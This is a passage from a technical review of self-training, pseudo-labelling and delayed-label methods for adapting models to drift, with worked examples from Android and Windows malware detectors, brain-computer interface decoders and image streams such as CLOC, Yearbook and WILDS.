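ADAPT helped most where the static model had deteriorated most. Elsewhere there was little to gain, and a few combinations of model and dataset did slightly worse. On the Android data, the improvement came mainly from catching more malware. With the neural network on APIGraph, ADAPT cut the share of malware missed from 50% to 29% and the share of benign apps wrongly flagged from 1.7% to 0.8%. But even the best result on Drebin left 57% of the malware undetected.

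The comparison may also favour ADAPT somewhat. Its settings were chosen using six months of true labels that weren't used for training. A company that had those labels would probably train on them too, and its static model would then be six months more up to date at the start of the test. However, the EMBER test reused the settings from BODMAS, which has the same features, and ADAPT still improved the result by 1.2 points, which is some evidence that its settings can transfer between similar datasets.

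Alam and colleagues removed ADAPT's components one at a time and measured F1 over the first six test months of APIGraph.

| F1 (%) | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADAPT | 83.6 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| High fixed threshold for both classes | 80.8 | 86.4 | 81.2 |
| No augmentation | 82.3 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| No mixup | 83.5 | 86.5 | 81.5 |

The separate thresholds mattered for the random forest and the neural network but made little difference to XGBoost. Six months is too short to tell which component best prevents errors from building up over years.

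Results on two Android datasets may not carry over to a third. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found striking differences in detector performance between two widely used Android datasets covering the same period.

### When self-training did worse than no update

Alam and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver++ and three other earlier methods. They changed Adaptive Random Forest, which normally learns from true labels, to use confident pseudo-labels. Insomnia, designed to detect network intrusions, uses one model to pseudo-label examples on which another has low confidence. MORSE trains a neural network to make the same prediction for lightly and heavily altered versions of an example.

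| F1 (%) | Drebin | APIGraph | BODMAS | EMBER | PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best static model | 44.9 | 66.5 | 99.2 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| Static neural network | 40.9 | 57.0 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 97.4 |
| DroidEvolver++ | 34.7 | 42.3 | 90.8 | 76.9 | 60.8 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 34.0 | 61.1 | 97.5 | 69.7 | 29.7 |
| Insomnia | 49.8 | 68.1 | 97.2 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| MORSE | 41.2 | 75.3 | 98.8 | 89.8 | 97.4 |
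| Best result with ADAPT | 57.1 | 76.8 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 99.1 |

On the Windows and PDF files, none of the four earlier methods beat the best static model. When drift is mild, self-training has little to correct but can still add errors. DroidEvolver++ and Adaptive Random Forest did worse than the best static model on all five datasets.

Adaptive Random Forest's F1 of 69.7% on EMBER is misleading, because the model wrongly flagged 92% of the benign files. Since 53% of the test files were malicious, a detector that flagged every file would have had an F1 of about 69%. On the PDF files, by contrast, Adaptive Random Forest missed 80% of the malware.

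MORSE looks better when compared with a static neural network, the type of model it uses. It matched or beat that model on all five datasets and was only 1.5 points behind the best ADAPT result on APIGraph. Part of ADAPT's advantage is that it also works with XGBoost, which was the better static model on all five datasets. *Classifier-Dependent Benefits of Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Android Malware Attribution* (2026) likewise concludes that the value of pseudo-labels depends on the classifier.

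Results were similar on a harder task, classifying Windows files as benign or as one of ten malware families. On EMBER, static XGBoost had an average F1 of 62.4% across the classes. ADAPT raised this to 65.2%, while MORSE scored 58.4%, Insomnia 52.7% and Adaptive Random Forest 11.0%.

### Errors over several years

The APIGraph test lasted five and a half years, long enough to see whether ADAPT's own errors would build up. Its benign pseudo-labels stayed fairly accurate. Alam and colleagues credit the high threshold, but it must also help that 93% of the test apps were benign. The malware pseudo-labels were less reliable, and their errors grew, especially after about four years.

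With ADAPT, XGBoost wrongly flagged 2.3% of benign apps over the whole test, compared with 1.0% without it. The neural network also received many wrong labels but flagged fewer benign apps than its static version, perhaps because neural networks tolerate noisy labels better when trained with augmentation.

With ADAPT, XGBoost had an average F1 of 83.7% in the first test year and 73.2% over the whole period. Alam and colleagues consider the first year the more realistic guide because few people would run a detector for five years without new labels. Insomnia maintained its performance on the same data for about two years, then declined sharply.

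Keeping the original labelled apps in the training data seems to be an important safeguard. In a separate test, Alam and colleagues removed them after the first training and retrained XGBoost on pseudo-labels alone. On Drebin, F1 in the first year was less than two points lower than with the full method. On APIGraph, this version was slightly better than the static model early on, but over the longer period its average F1 was 61.2%, below the static model's 66.5%.

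When the original data stays in the training set, thousands of correct labels help counteract wrong pseudo-labels every month. The algorithm, as Alam and colleagues write it, also discards pseudo-labels from earlier months. A tree-based model retrained from scratch can then repeat an old mistake only if the previous month's model makes it again when assigning new pseudo-labels. But the original labels become less useful as they age, and by the end of the APIGraph test they described malware from six years earlier.

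### Fifty labels a month

Alam and colleagues then allowed 50 true labels a month, using XGBoost on both Android datasets. They compared labeling 50 random apps with labeling the 50 the model was least certain about, and then added ADAPT's pseudo-labels for the remaining apps.

| F1 (%) | Drebin | APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random labels | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| 50 labels for the least certain apps | 81.3 | 88.7 |
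| The same, with ADAPT | 81.7 | 89.4 |

Choosing which apps to label raised F1 by 18.8 and 9.5 points. Once the detector had these well-chosen labels, adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels raised F1 by only another 0.4 and 0.7 points.

The choice of which apps to label matters so much partly because malware is rare. An average month of the Drebin test has about 1,160 apps, of which only 46 are malicious. Fifty random labels would include about two of those, while fifty well-chosen labels could cover them all. Apps near the decision boundary are more likely to include new kinds of malware that the detector doesn't recognise.

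F1 also hides a trade-off on APIGraph. Adding ADAPT reduced the share of malware missed from 15.8% to 9.6%, but raised the share of benign apps wrongly flagged from 0.36% to 0.79%. Over the whole test, it caught roughly 870 more malicious apps and raised roughly 750 more false alarms. Someone who considers a missed attack much worse than a false alarm might find ADAPT worthwhile despite the small change in F1.

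Pseudo-labels helped more when the task was to identify the malware's family. With ten families and no benign files, 50 well-chosen labels a month gave an F1 of 77.1% on EMBER. Adding ADAPT raised that to 83.8%, and raised F1 on BODMAS by 2.3 points. Fifty labels across ten families is only about five per family, so the model has more to gain from unlabelled files.

These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. On Drebin, XGBoost scored 81.3% with 50 chosen labels a month but only 68.3% as the Oracle, which had true labels for retraining. On APIGraph it scored 88.7% and 85.5%. Fewer labels can't contain more information than all of them, so the two set-ups must differ in some other way.

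The 50-label tests add each month's labels to a growing training set, which after a year contains 600 recent apps with true labels in addition to the original data. If the Oracle follows the main algorithm, it discards each month's labels when the next month arrives. The 50-label tests also had their own search for settings. Alam and colleagues don't explain the gap, so forgetting is only a likely cause. For the same reasons, the difference between ADAPT's 57.1% and the 62.5% with random labels doesn't show how many true labels its pseudo-labels are worth.

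*LFreeDA* (2025) makes that kind of comparison directly for Windows malware and reports that its method, with no new labels, matched leading methods that had true labels for 300 of the new files. It criticises ordinary self-training for labelling new files with a model that was trained without them. LFreeDA instead trains on old labelled files and new unlabelled ones together, then assigns pseudo-labels and removes the doubtful ones.

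### Apps designed to corrupt the update

All of these tests replayed old apps, whose authors were trying to evade the detectors of their time but weren't reacting to ADAPT. If a detector learns from the apps it receives, attackers can also poison it by submitting apps that teach it something wrong.

Human labels don't fully prevent an attacker from manipulating the model. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* describes an attacker who submits apps designed to be chosen for labelling. An analyst labels each one correctly, but the apps' unusual combinations of features slowly move the decision boundary until other malware can evade detection. Every published form of active learning for malware carries the same risk, and no one had a reliable defence.

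Pseudo-labels let an attacker poison the training data without involving an analyst. If a malicious app gets a benign score above ADAPT's threshold, ADAPT adds it to the training data as benign, and the next model may be more likely to classify similar malware as benign. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning could make ADAPT repeatedly miss the same malware, and leave defences to future work.

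Adding 50 labels a month doesn't necessarily close this gap. Because of the self lock-in that Krempl and Spiliopoulou described, uncertainty sampling skips malware that the model confidently classifies as benign, and ADAPT trains on that malware with the wrong label. Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder make the more general criticism that sampling near the boundary has no theoretical basis for improving adaptation to the new distribution. Krempl and Spiliopoulou propose labelling a few random apps as well, but this would give analysts only a small chance of finding the mistake if such malware is rare.

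## Brain implants that recalibrate from corrected text

ADAPT's pseudo-labels came from the detector being trained, so ADAPT had no independent check on the detector's mistakes. An implant that turns brain activity into text can use a better source of labels, because most of what people write is plausible English.

An intracortical brain–computer interface records neural activity through small electrodes in the cortex. A decoder translates it into letters, speech sounds or cursor movements, which lets some paralysed people write, talk or use a computer. The input X is the neural activity, and the label Y is what the person intended.

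### Why the signals drift

The electrodes shift and degrade, the neurons change, and users vary how they attempt a movement. A neuron's baseline firing rate can change within minutes, and the movements it responds to can change over days. The same neural activity then corresponds to a different intended movement, so the labelling rule has changed.

In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in 73 sessions over five years with one man, known as T5. Baseline changes push the cursor steadily in one direction. After one to two weeks, this push was typically 79% as strong as the user's own maximum effort, enough to make control almost impossible. Subtracting an updated average easily corrects it, but changes in the neurons' preferred directions are harder to repair. The weights of cursor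 decoders trained on different parts of one session typically differed by an angle of 41°, compared with 71° for sessions one to two weeks apart. An angle of 90° would mean no overlap.

Here too, drift is easier to detect than to repair. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* describes a measure of instability computed from neural activity alone. It correlated with changes in cursor performance at 0.93 in one participant and 0.72 in another. The measure can indicate when to recalibrate, but not how to decode the new activity.

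The usual repair is to collect true labels by having the user stop what they are doing to copy sentences from a screen or move the cursor to known targets. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier speech implant whose user attempted 260 to 480 sentences at the start of each day, then waited up to 30 minutes for the computation to finish.

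### From corrected sentence to pseudo-label

Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested a way to recalibrate without such sessions, called CORP (Continual Online Recalibration with Pseudo-labels). T5, who has a spinal cord injury, attempted to write by hand while two arrays of 96 electrodes recorded from the hand area of his motor cortex. The system processed each sentence as follows:

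1. A recurrent neural network, the decoder, converted the activity into probabilities for letters and punctuation marks.
2. A language model that scores sequences of three words used these probabilities to find likely sentences, with a vocabulary of 130,000 words.
3. A larger language model, GPT-2 XL, rescored the best candidates, and the winner appeared on the screen.
4. The winning sentence became the pseudo-label, and the decoder trained to produce its letters from the same recording. The training loss allows for every possible timing of the letters, so nobody has to mark when T5 wrote each one.
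5. The training data mixed the day's sentences with earlier ones, including some with true labels. This replay protects against forgetting and against overfitting to a few new sentences. The system also added noise and random baseline shifts to the recordings.
6. Training stopped once the loss fell below a threshold, because further training would have fitted the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

An update took about 9 seconds, compared with about 36 seconds to write a sentence.

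### Results over 403 days

T5 used the system in 15 evaluation sessions over 403 days, about one a month. In each session he wrote some sentences with a static decoder and others with CORP. He copied the sentences from a screen, so the researchers knew the true text, but they withheld it from the system.

Before language-model correction, the decoder got 3.2% of characters wrong on the first day. With CORP, this error averaged 6.35% over the later sessions and was 6.18% at the end. It was usually higher at the start of a session and fell as T5 wrote more. After language-model correction, word accuracy averaged 93.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

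Fan and colleagues also replayed recordings from days 28 to 228 to compare CORP with other methods.

| Word error (%) | Live sessions | Replayed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Static decoder | 26.51 | 23.15 |
| Aligning new activity with day 0 | – | 23.03 |
| CORP | 6.16 | 3.68 |
| CORP with true labels | – | 2.05 |

The static decoder's output also went through the language model, so correcting the text was not enough. Most of the difference came from training on the corrected text. On the replayed recordings, CORP achieved over 90% of the improvement that true labels brought. That comparison somewhat favors CORP, because Fan and colleagues had tuned its settings further after the live sessions. The later tuning doesn't affect the live result.

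About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. The alignment method, which matches the distribution of new inputs to that of old ones, barely helped. It had worked for cursor control, but handwriting involves more complex neural activity, which may be harder to align.

### What the language model adds

Plain self-training uses the decoder's own letters as pseudo-labels. When Fan and colleagues tried this on the replayed recordings, the character error was 19.2%, compared with 4.8% for full CORP. Removing replay from CORP raised its error only to 6.4%, and removing the added noise and baseline shifts raised it to 5.9%.

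The language model helps because it learned from a large collection of text which words tend to go together. The decoder has no such information, and nothing that happens to the electrodes changes it. Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, who adapted CORP to attempted speech, give a formula for combining the two sources. Each candidate sentence s gets the score

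α · log P_decoder(s) + log P_language(s)

with α = 0.8, and the sentence with the highest score wins.

Suppose a user writes "a glass of water", but the signal for "t" has drifted and now looks more like "f". The decoder assigns "wafer" twice the probability of "water". If the language model assigns "a glass of water" 1,000 times the probability of "a glass of wafer", the combined odds favor "water" by 500 to 1. The decoder then trains on the drifted signal with the label "t", which should also help with other words that contain the letter. Self-training on the decoder's output would have used the label "f" and reinforced the error.

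The same process can introduce an error. Suppose the user writes "ask Davit", and the decoder correctly rates "Davit" as ten times as likely as "David". If the language model rates "David" as 100 times as likely, the system chooses "David" by about 16 to 1. The sentence is fluent, but the decoder then trains on the neural activity for "t" with the label "d". If the user mentions Davit every day, the same wrong label keeps recurring. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists negation and unusual expressions as other cases where fluency can conflict with what the user meant.

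Fan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong pseudo-labels by randomly changing letters in the true sentences. The retrained decoder's error rose almost in proportion to the label error, though somewhat more slowly. This test probably understates the danger, because random mistakes partly cancel out, while a language model tends to make the same substitution each time.

### When the first guesses are too poor

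Feghhi and colleagues' version, DietCORP, takes a single training step per sentence, using 64 altered copies of the recording, and replays no earlier data. They trained a decoder on 12 days of labelled recordings from another participant, T12, then tested it on recordings from eight later days. Word error stayed between 27% and 31% with DietCORP, but ranged from 31% to 65% without it.

*ALIGN* (Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results when DietCORP started after a longer gap. On T12's recordings, a standard decoder had a word error rate of 56% in the first adapted session and more than 90% from the second session on. A decoder trained on only five sessions from a third participant, T15, had a word error rate of 51% at 71 days after the last labelled session, 87% at 84 days and 99% at 86 days.

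A language model can choose between "water" and "wafer", but if the decoder gets most of the sounds wrong, the true sentence may not be among the likely candidates. The language model then selects another fluent sentence, the decoder trains on it, and the decoder's next output is worse. DietCORP's lack of replay may have contributed, since it has no true labels to counteract the wrong ones.

The length of the gap between sessions probably matters less than how accurate the decoder still is when the gap ends. CORP recovered after long breaks between T5's sessions, but even his static decoder got about three-quarters of words right after correction.

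Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to improve the decoder that DietCORP starts from. Their method, ALIGN, uses unlabelled recordings from later days to train the decoder so that a second network cannot predict a recording's day from the decoder's internal features. With this decoder, DietCORP kept the word error rate between 29% and 33% on T12's test sessions, but on T15's the rate still rose from 45% to 72%.

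### Inferring where the user wanted to go

Cursor movements have no grammar, but people usually move a cursor towards a target and stop when they reach it. Wilson and colleagues used this pattern to infer labels afterwards.

Suppose a user aims at a button directly to the right, but drift makes the cursor head up and to the right. The user sees the error, steers back down and stops on the button. The endpoint suggests that the user was aiming at the button all along, so the earlier neural activity is labeled with the direction to the button instead of the direction the cursor moved.

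Their method, PRI-T, does this with a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of hidden states from observations. The hidden state is the target, which can be any cell of a 20 × 20 grid on the screen, and the observations are the cursor's position and velocity. The model finds the most likely sequence of targets and a confidence for each moment. The decoder then retrains on these targets, with more weight on those with higher confidence.

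After 60 days of simulated drift, a static decoder needed 9.6 seconds to reach a target. With daily updates, PRI-T needed 1.5 seconds, the same as a decoder retrained on true labels. With a single update after 60 days, PRI-T still needed 7.9 seconds, so updating in small steps mattered here, as it did for the school portraits.

Aligning each day's activity with the previous day's was about half as fast as retraining on true labels, and some sessions were uncontrollable. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this is because neural activity can form a round cloud when a user moves equally often in every direction. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so it is impossible to tell from the inputs how far the preferred directions have turned. This resembles the two-stream problem. Each alignment also adds a small error that later alignments cannot remove. PRI-T can correct earlier errors because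 the user keeps steering towards the real target.

T5 then used PRI-T for 28 days without any new true labels. PRI-T consistently outperformed both a static decoder and alignment with the first day, especially when his neural activity had changed most. For a second participant, T11, the researchers tested PRI-T only on recordings of everyday computer use, such as e-mail and web browsing. With more data, PRI-T came closer to the performance of a decoder trained on true labels but did not match it.

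### Sentences the user confirms

T15, a man whom ALS has left paralysed and with severely impaired speech, uses an implant that decodes attempted speech. In the 2024 system, he could mark each sentence as correct or incorrect by looking at a button on the screen. According to Yang and colleagues, the decoder was then updated using the sentences he confirmed as correct. Over 29 days of using the system only for his own purposes, he asked for recalibration three times. Each recalibration took about 7.5 minutes and 20 prompted sentences.

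Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he used a later version at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, producing 183,060 sentences. By his own ratings, the system got 53% of them exactly right and 26% mostly right, and he corrected another 13%. On prompted sentences, the latest decoder got 99.2% of words right.

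Some sentences contained errors but still read fluently. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. CORP would have trained on that sentence without correcting it, but his rating kept it out of the training data.

Unlike the ideal filter in the water-leak test, training only on confirmed sentences can leave the decoder something to learn, because T15 rated the text after the language model had corrected it. The decoder may have got some sounds wrong in a sentence he confirmed, and it can learn from those errors.

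The system also uses confirmed sentences to check its updates. It sets aside about a third of new sentences for validation and keeps an update only if it improves performance on them.

The home study doesn't show how much confirmation contributed, because the decoder, the interface and T15's way of speaking all changed over the two years. He could also add up to 20 prompted sentences a day. The cursor decoder still needed a calibration task, which took about nine minutes a day in the latest version.

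### How unlabelled these methods are

CORP and DietCORP need no new labels during use, and the user never indicates whether a sentence is right. Both still need a good initial decoder trained on labelled data. T5's decoder had been trained on 21 earlier sessions, and recalibration worked better with more days of training data, up to about ten.

PRI-T also needs no labels, but the user's steering and stopping give some information about the true target after the decoder has made its prediction. Its inferred targets are therefore more like late, noisy labels than ordinary pseudo-labels. The sentences T15 confirmed are true labels, apart from occasional mistakes. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button for fewer than 1% of sentences, though nobody could check this independently.

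All of these results come from four people, and only T5 and T15 used the methods live. Their signals may also differ in stability. T5's cursor signals changed greatly within two weeks, whereas on three of T15's four arrays, the pattern of electrodes that responded to speech remained fairly similar after 18 months. The two studies measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a method that keeps up with one person's drift may fall behind another's.

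## Photographs and satellite images whose labels arrive late

T15 could confirm a sentence soon after producing it, but most labels take longer. After surgery, doctors need weeks of checks before they can record a recovery or a complication, and by then newer patients may be following a different pattern. A model can train only on cases with known outcomes, or it can also try to learn from the newest cases before their labels arrive.

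Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared these options on four image streams in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*. Their experiments took about 25,000 GPU hours.

### What a delay costs

At each step, the model gets a batch of new images and predicts their labels. It then receives the true labels for the batch from d steps earlier and updates. Every image gets a label in the end, whereas in test-time adaptation none does, as *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) points out in comparing the two set-ups. The four streams are:

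- CLOC, 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014, where the task is to say which of 712 places each one shows
- CGLM, 430,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks
- FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2017, where the task is to identify the land use
- Yearbook, 33,431 US school portraits from 1930 to 2013, where the task is again to classify students by gender

The simplest learner trains only on images whose labels have arrived, using the newest labelled batch plus a random selection of older labelled images stored in memory. The table shows its accuracy over the whole stream.

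| Accuracy when waiting for labels (%) | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 20.3 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| CGLM | 24.1 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| FMoW | 63.0 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Yearbook | 97.0 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 63.0 |

On CLOC, a delay of 10 steps reduced accuracy about half as much as a delay of 100 steps did. On CGLM, it reduced accuracy more than four-fifths as much. Cutting the delay from 100 steps to 50 would therefore raise accuracy by only about one percentage point on CLOC and half a point on CGLM.

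On Yearbook, 10 steps cover about three years and 100 steps cover 34. With the longest delay, the learner had no labels for the first 100 of roughly 260 batches and could only guess, so part of the fall to 63% comes from the late start. Drift also lowered accuracy. In the 1970s, when long hair and afros became common among male students, accuracy dropped whether or not labels were delayed. Without a delay, it recovered quickly. With a three-year delay, it fell further but recovered almost as fast. With longer delays, it fell further still and recovered more slowly.

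More computation did not reliably make up for late labels. In separate runs on CLOC with a delay of 100 steps, accuracy ended between 9.3% and 9.6% regardless of the amount of computation. On CGLM with the same delay, twelve times the computation raised accuracy from 3.4% to 12.8%, but without a delay it raised accuracy from 4.5% to 22.2%.

### Learning from images that have no label yet

Csaba and colleagues then added three ways of using the unlabelled images. Self-supervised training teaches the network a task that needs no labels, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same image. Pseudo-labelling uses predictions from a slowly changing copy of the model as labels. For test-time adaptation, they tried Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA, the methods from the section on image classifiers. Each step ended with one update on the newest images, made to a temporary copy of the model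 so that it wouldn't affect later training.

Every method had the same computing budget per step. Training on unlabelled images alongside labelled ones takes about twice as much computation per update, so self-supervised training and pseudo-labelling made half as many updates as the learner that waits for labels. Test-time adaptation made one fewer labelled update per step. The table shows the best method of each kind, after tuning on the first tenth of the stream. The last row is the researchers' own method.

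| Accuracy with a delay of 50 steps (%) | CLOC | CGLM | FMoW | Yearbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for labels | 12.8 | 15.3 | 57.8 | 76.5 |
| With self-supervised training | 12.6 | 13.3 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
| With pseudo-labels | 12.5 | 12.7 | 55.8 | 77.0 |
| With test-time adaptation | 9.5 | 9.4 | 46.0 | 78.9 |
| Training on similar old images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 61.3 | 77.1 |

The paper's claim that none of 12 existing methods beat waiting for labels holds on three streams but not on Yearbook, where test-time adaptation was ahead by 2.4 points here and by 3.8 points with a delay of 100 steps.

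Test-time adaptation needs mostly correct predictions to learn from. On CLOC and CGLM, more than four in five predictions were wrong even without adaptation, while on Yearbook most were right. Wrong predictions can't be the whole explanation, because adaptation lowered accuracy by 12 points on FMoW, where the waiting model was right more than half the time. Csaba and colleagues suspect that the streams violate assumptions behind these methods, but don't establish which ones.

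The case against self-supervised training is weaker. Csaba and colleagues attribute its poor results to the computing budget, and on the first tenth of CLOC they also compared methods with equal numbers of updates. With five updates per step, the self-supervised method BYOL reached 9.6%, compared with 7.5% for waiting. Doubling the waiting learner's updates to ten, which makes the amount of computation about equal, left it at 7.4%, so BYOL still did better in this test. Self-supervised training did worse on CGLM despite a fairly large computing budget, which suggests that BYOL's advantage doesn't generalise.

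### Old images that resemble the new ones

Their own method, Importance Weighted Memory Sampling, uses the new images only to decide which old ones to train on:

1. The model predicts a label for each new image.
2. The algorithm finds the stored images whose true label matches that prediction.
3. It samples from these, favouring images whose features are most similar to those of the new image.
4. The model trains on the sampled images, with their true labels, in place of the newest labelled batch.

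A wrong prediction in step 1 leads to a poor choice of examples, but it never puts a wrong label into the training data. This removes the main source of self-reinforcing error. The algorithm adds negligible computation because it stores each image's features when it first makes a prediction.

On CGLM, the method recovered all of the accuracy lost to a delay of 10 steps and 87% of the accuracy lost to a delay of 100 steps. On FMoW with a delay of 10 steps, it scored 64.0%, slightly higher than the ordinary learner scored with no delay. On CLOC, it recovered between 16% and 33% of the lost accuracy.

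Some of the benefit comes from leaving out the newest labelled batch, because its labels were already out of date and the ordinary learner had overfitted to them. On CGLM with a delay of 10 steps, replacing that batch with random old images raised accuracy from 14.8% to 18.4%, and replacing it with similar old images raised it to 23.3%. Choosing images by similarity alone, without first matching them by class, gave only 15.7%, compared with 23.5% for the full method in the same test.

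The method must fail if the memory holds nothing like the new images. No labelled portrait from the 1950s shows a male student with an afro, and the method did little better on Yearbook than waiting did. It must also fail if the labelling rule changes. In stream B, the stored examples that most resemble an input at 0.6 all have the label 1, but the correct label is now 0, so training on them keeps the boundary at 0.5.

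CLOC is also difficult because some of its photographs contain no clue to their location. A close-up of a flower may look very similar to a stored photograph of one in another country, and training on that match teaches the model nothing useful about the place.

### Unlabelled images from real shifts

In an earlier comparison, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) found that unlabelled data helps less on real shifts than on standard tests such as adapting from photographs to sketches. Their paper, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets with real shifts, creating WILDS 2.0. The researchers tuned each method on labelled data from a separate shift, so no labels from the final test data influenced the settings.

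Three of the datasets involve classifying images. In Camelyon17, the model predicts whether tissue from a new hospital contains a tumour. FMoW has the same satellite task as above, with training images from before 2013 and test images from after. In iWildCam, the model identifies the animal in photographs from new wildlife cameras.

| Score on the new data (%) | Camelyon17, accuracy | FMoW, accuracy in worst region | iWildCam, macro F1 |
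|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary training, extra images labelled | – | 58.7 | 44.0 |

CORAL and DANN train the network to produce similar features for old and new images. SwAV pre-trains the network with self-supervision before it is trained on the labels. The other three methods are kinds of self-training.

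Only Noisy Student and SwAV beat ordinary training, and only on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On the other five datasets, which cover wheat detection, molecules and product reviews among other subjects, no method clearly improved on ordinary training. The best gain on FMoW was only about an eighth of the gain from true labels for the same images.

Ordinary training in this table includes data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. On Camelyon17, augmentation alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than Noisy Student then added.

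FixMatch and Noisy Student both train on pseudo-labels for altered images, but Noisy Student scored almost 16 points higher on Camelyon17. FixMatch revises its pseudo-labels with every batch from the start, when the model is still poor. Noisy Student first trains a model fully on the true labels and then revises the pseudo-labels only a few times. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constant revision may do harm.

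Later work with stronger networks found a similar difference between the datasets. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) started from DINOv3, a large image model pretrained without labels. Unsupervised adaptation helped substantially on FMoW but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam. The adaptation methods were given unlabelled images from the test set itself, so a mismatch between cameras can't explain the iWildCam result. Such a mismatch may help explain the earlier failure in WILDS 2.0, where the unlabelled iWildCam images came from cameras other than those in the test. *ExPLoRA* (2024) reports that extra pretraining on iWildCam worked better with the original training images than with the additional unlabelled ones.

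Gardès and colleagues did much better with metadata, information such as place and time that already comes with an image. Their method trains the network to represent the region but discard the year on FMoW, and to discard the time of day on iWildCam. It then uses labels only to train a small classifier on top. The method scored 53.3 on FMoW and 52.9 on iWildCam without using any unlabelled test images. It therefore makes the model less sensitive to a shift in advance instead of adapting it afterwards, and someone has to know which metadata are irrelevant to the task.

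Adaptation to individual cameras has also improved. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) adjusts a model using a few images from each new setting. It reports a macro F1 of 39.2 on iWildCam, compared with 35.2 for ordinary training of the same network.

Pseudo-labels may also help choose between models. In a test on Camelyon17, *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) used them to decide when to stop training. Using labelled data from the old hospitals for this decision led to stopping late, after the model had overfitted to those hospitals. Using pseudo-labels for the new hospital led to a better choice in every run and reduced the average excess loss from 1.66 to 0.39.

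### Where to spend a few labels

Even a few labels from the current data can provide information that unlabelled inputs can't. Ten random labels were nearly always enough to distinguish streams A and B, and 50 well-chosen labels a month greatly improved the malware detector. But random labelling is inefficient when drift affects only a small part of the inputs. If the rule has changed for 1% of inputs, a random sample of 20 will include none of them 82% of the time.

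Labelling only the examples a model is unsure about risks self lock-in, as in the malware case, and also distorts estimates of accuracy. Suppose a model is unsure about a tenth of its inputs and gets 40% of those wrong, but only 1% of the rest, for an overall error of 4.9%. If drift raises the error on the confident predictions to 10%, the overall error rises to 13%, but the error measured on the uncertain inputs stays at 40%.

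*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) presents PASS, a method for models that predict a number, such as the price of electricity. PASS uses part of each step's label budget near past mistakes. It picks an earlier labelled example with a probability proportional to its squared error, then requests a label for a nearby point. An example with an error of 3 is therefore nine times as likely to be picked as one with an error of 1. PASS uses the rest of the budget to explore, dividing the input space into cells and favouring those it has gone longest without sampling. It raises an alarm when a running average of the errors' size or spread becomes too high.

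In simulations with 20 labels per step and drift in 1% of the input space, PASS used half its labels for exploration and detected sudden drift 39% sooner on average than random sampling with the same rate of false alarms. For a simple function of two inputs and a shift three times the size of the noise, the average detection delay was 18 steps with a fifth of the labels used for exploration, 21 with half and 25 with four-fifths.

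Weak drift was much harder to detect. When the shift was only as large as the noise, detection took at least 120 steps, or 2,400 labels, even though the chart would raise a false alarm about every 200 steps.

Pyeon and colleagues prove that exploration never permanently neglects any cell, but this guarantee has little practical value when there are many inputs. Their test with eight inputs and four intervals per input has 65,536 cells. With ten exploratory labels per step, visiting each cell once would take more than 6,500 steps. An image has far too many dimensions for such a grid, so PASS would need a compact set of features.

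PASS also generates the points to be labelled. On a real stream, one would presumably have to label the nearest input that had arrived instead. PASS assumes that labels come back immediately, an assumption that *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* criticises in an earlier method. PASS detects drift but does not retrain the model, although the labels it collects from the affected region are a start towards doing so.

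### Pseudo-labels until the true labels arrive

If every label eventually comes in, a model can train on a pseudo-label first and correct any mistake when the true label arrives. *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of this idea on 33 data streams, 22 of them synthetic, in which each label arrived 1,000 steps late.

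Two earlier methods, SkipE-RNN and SERMON, use rollback. They pseudo-label every new input and train on it immediately. If the true label later turns out to be different, they add a penalty to the training loss that pushes the model back towards an earlier saved state. This can undo a mistake, but it can also erase useful things learned since, and storing the earlier states takes a lot of memory.

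MIPLOSC is more selective, pseudo-labelling only inputs near the centre of a class. To correct a mistake, it trains on artificial examples generated around the mislabelled input.

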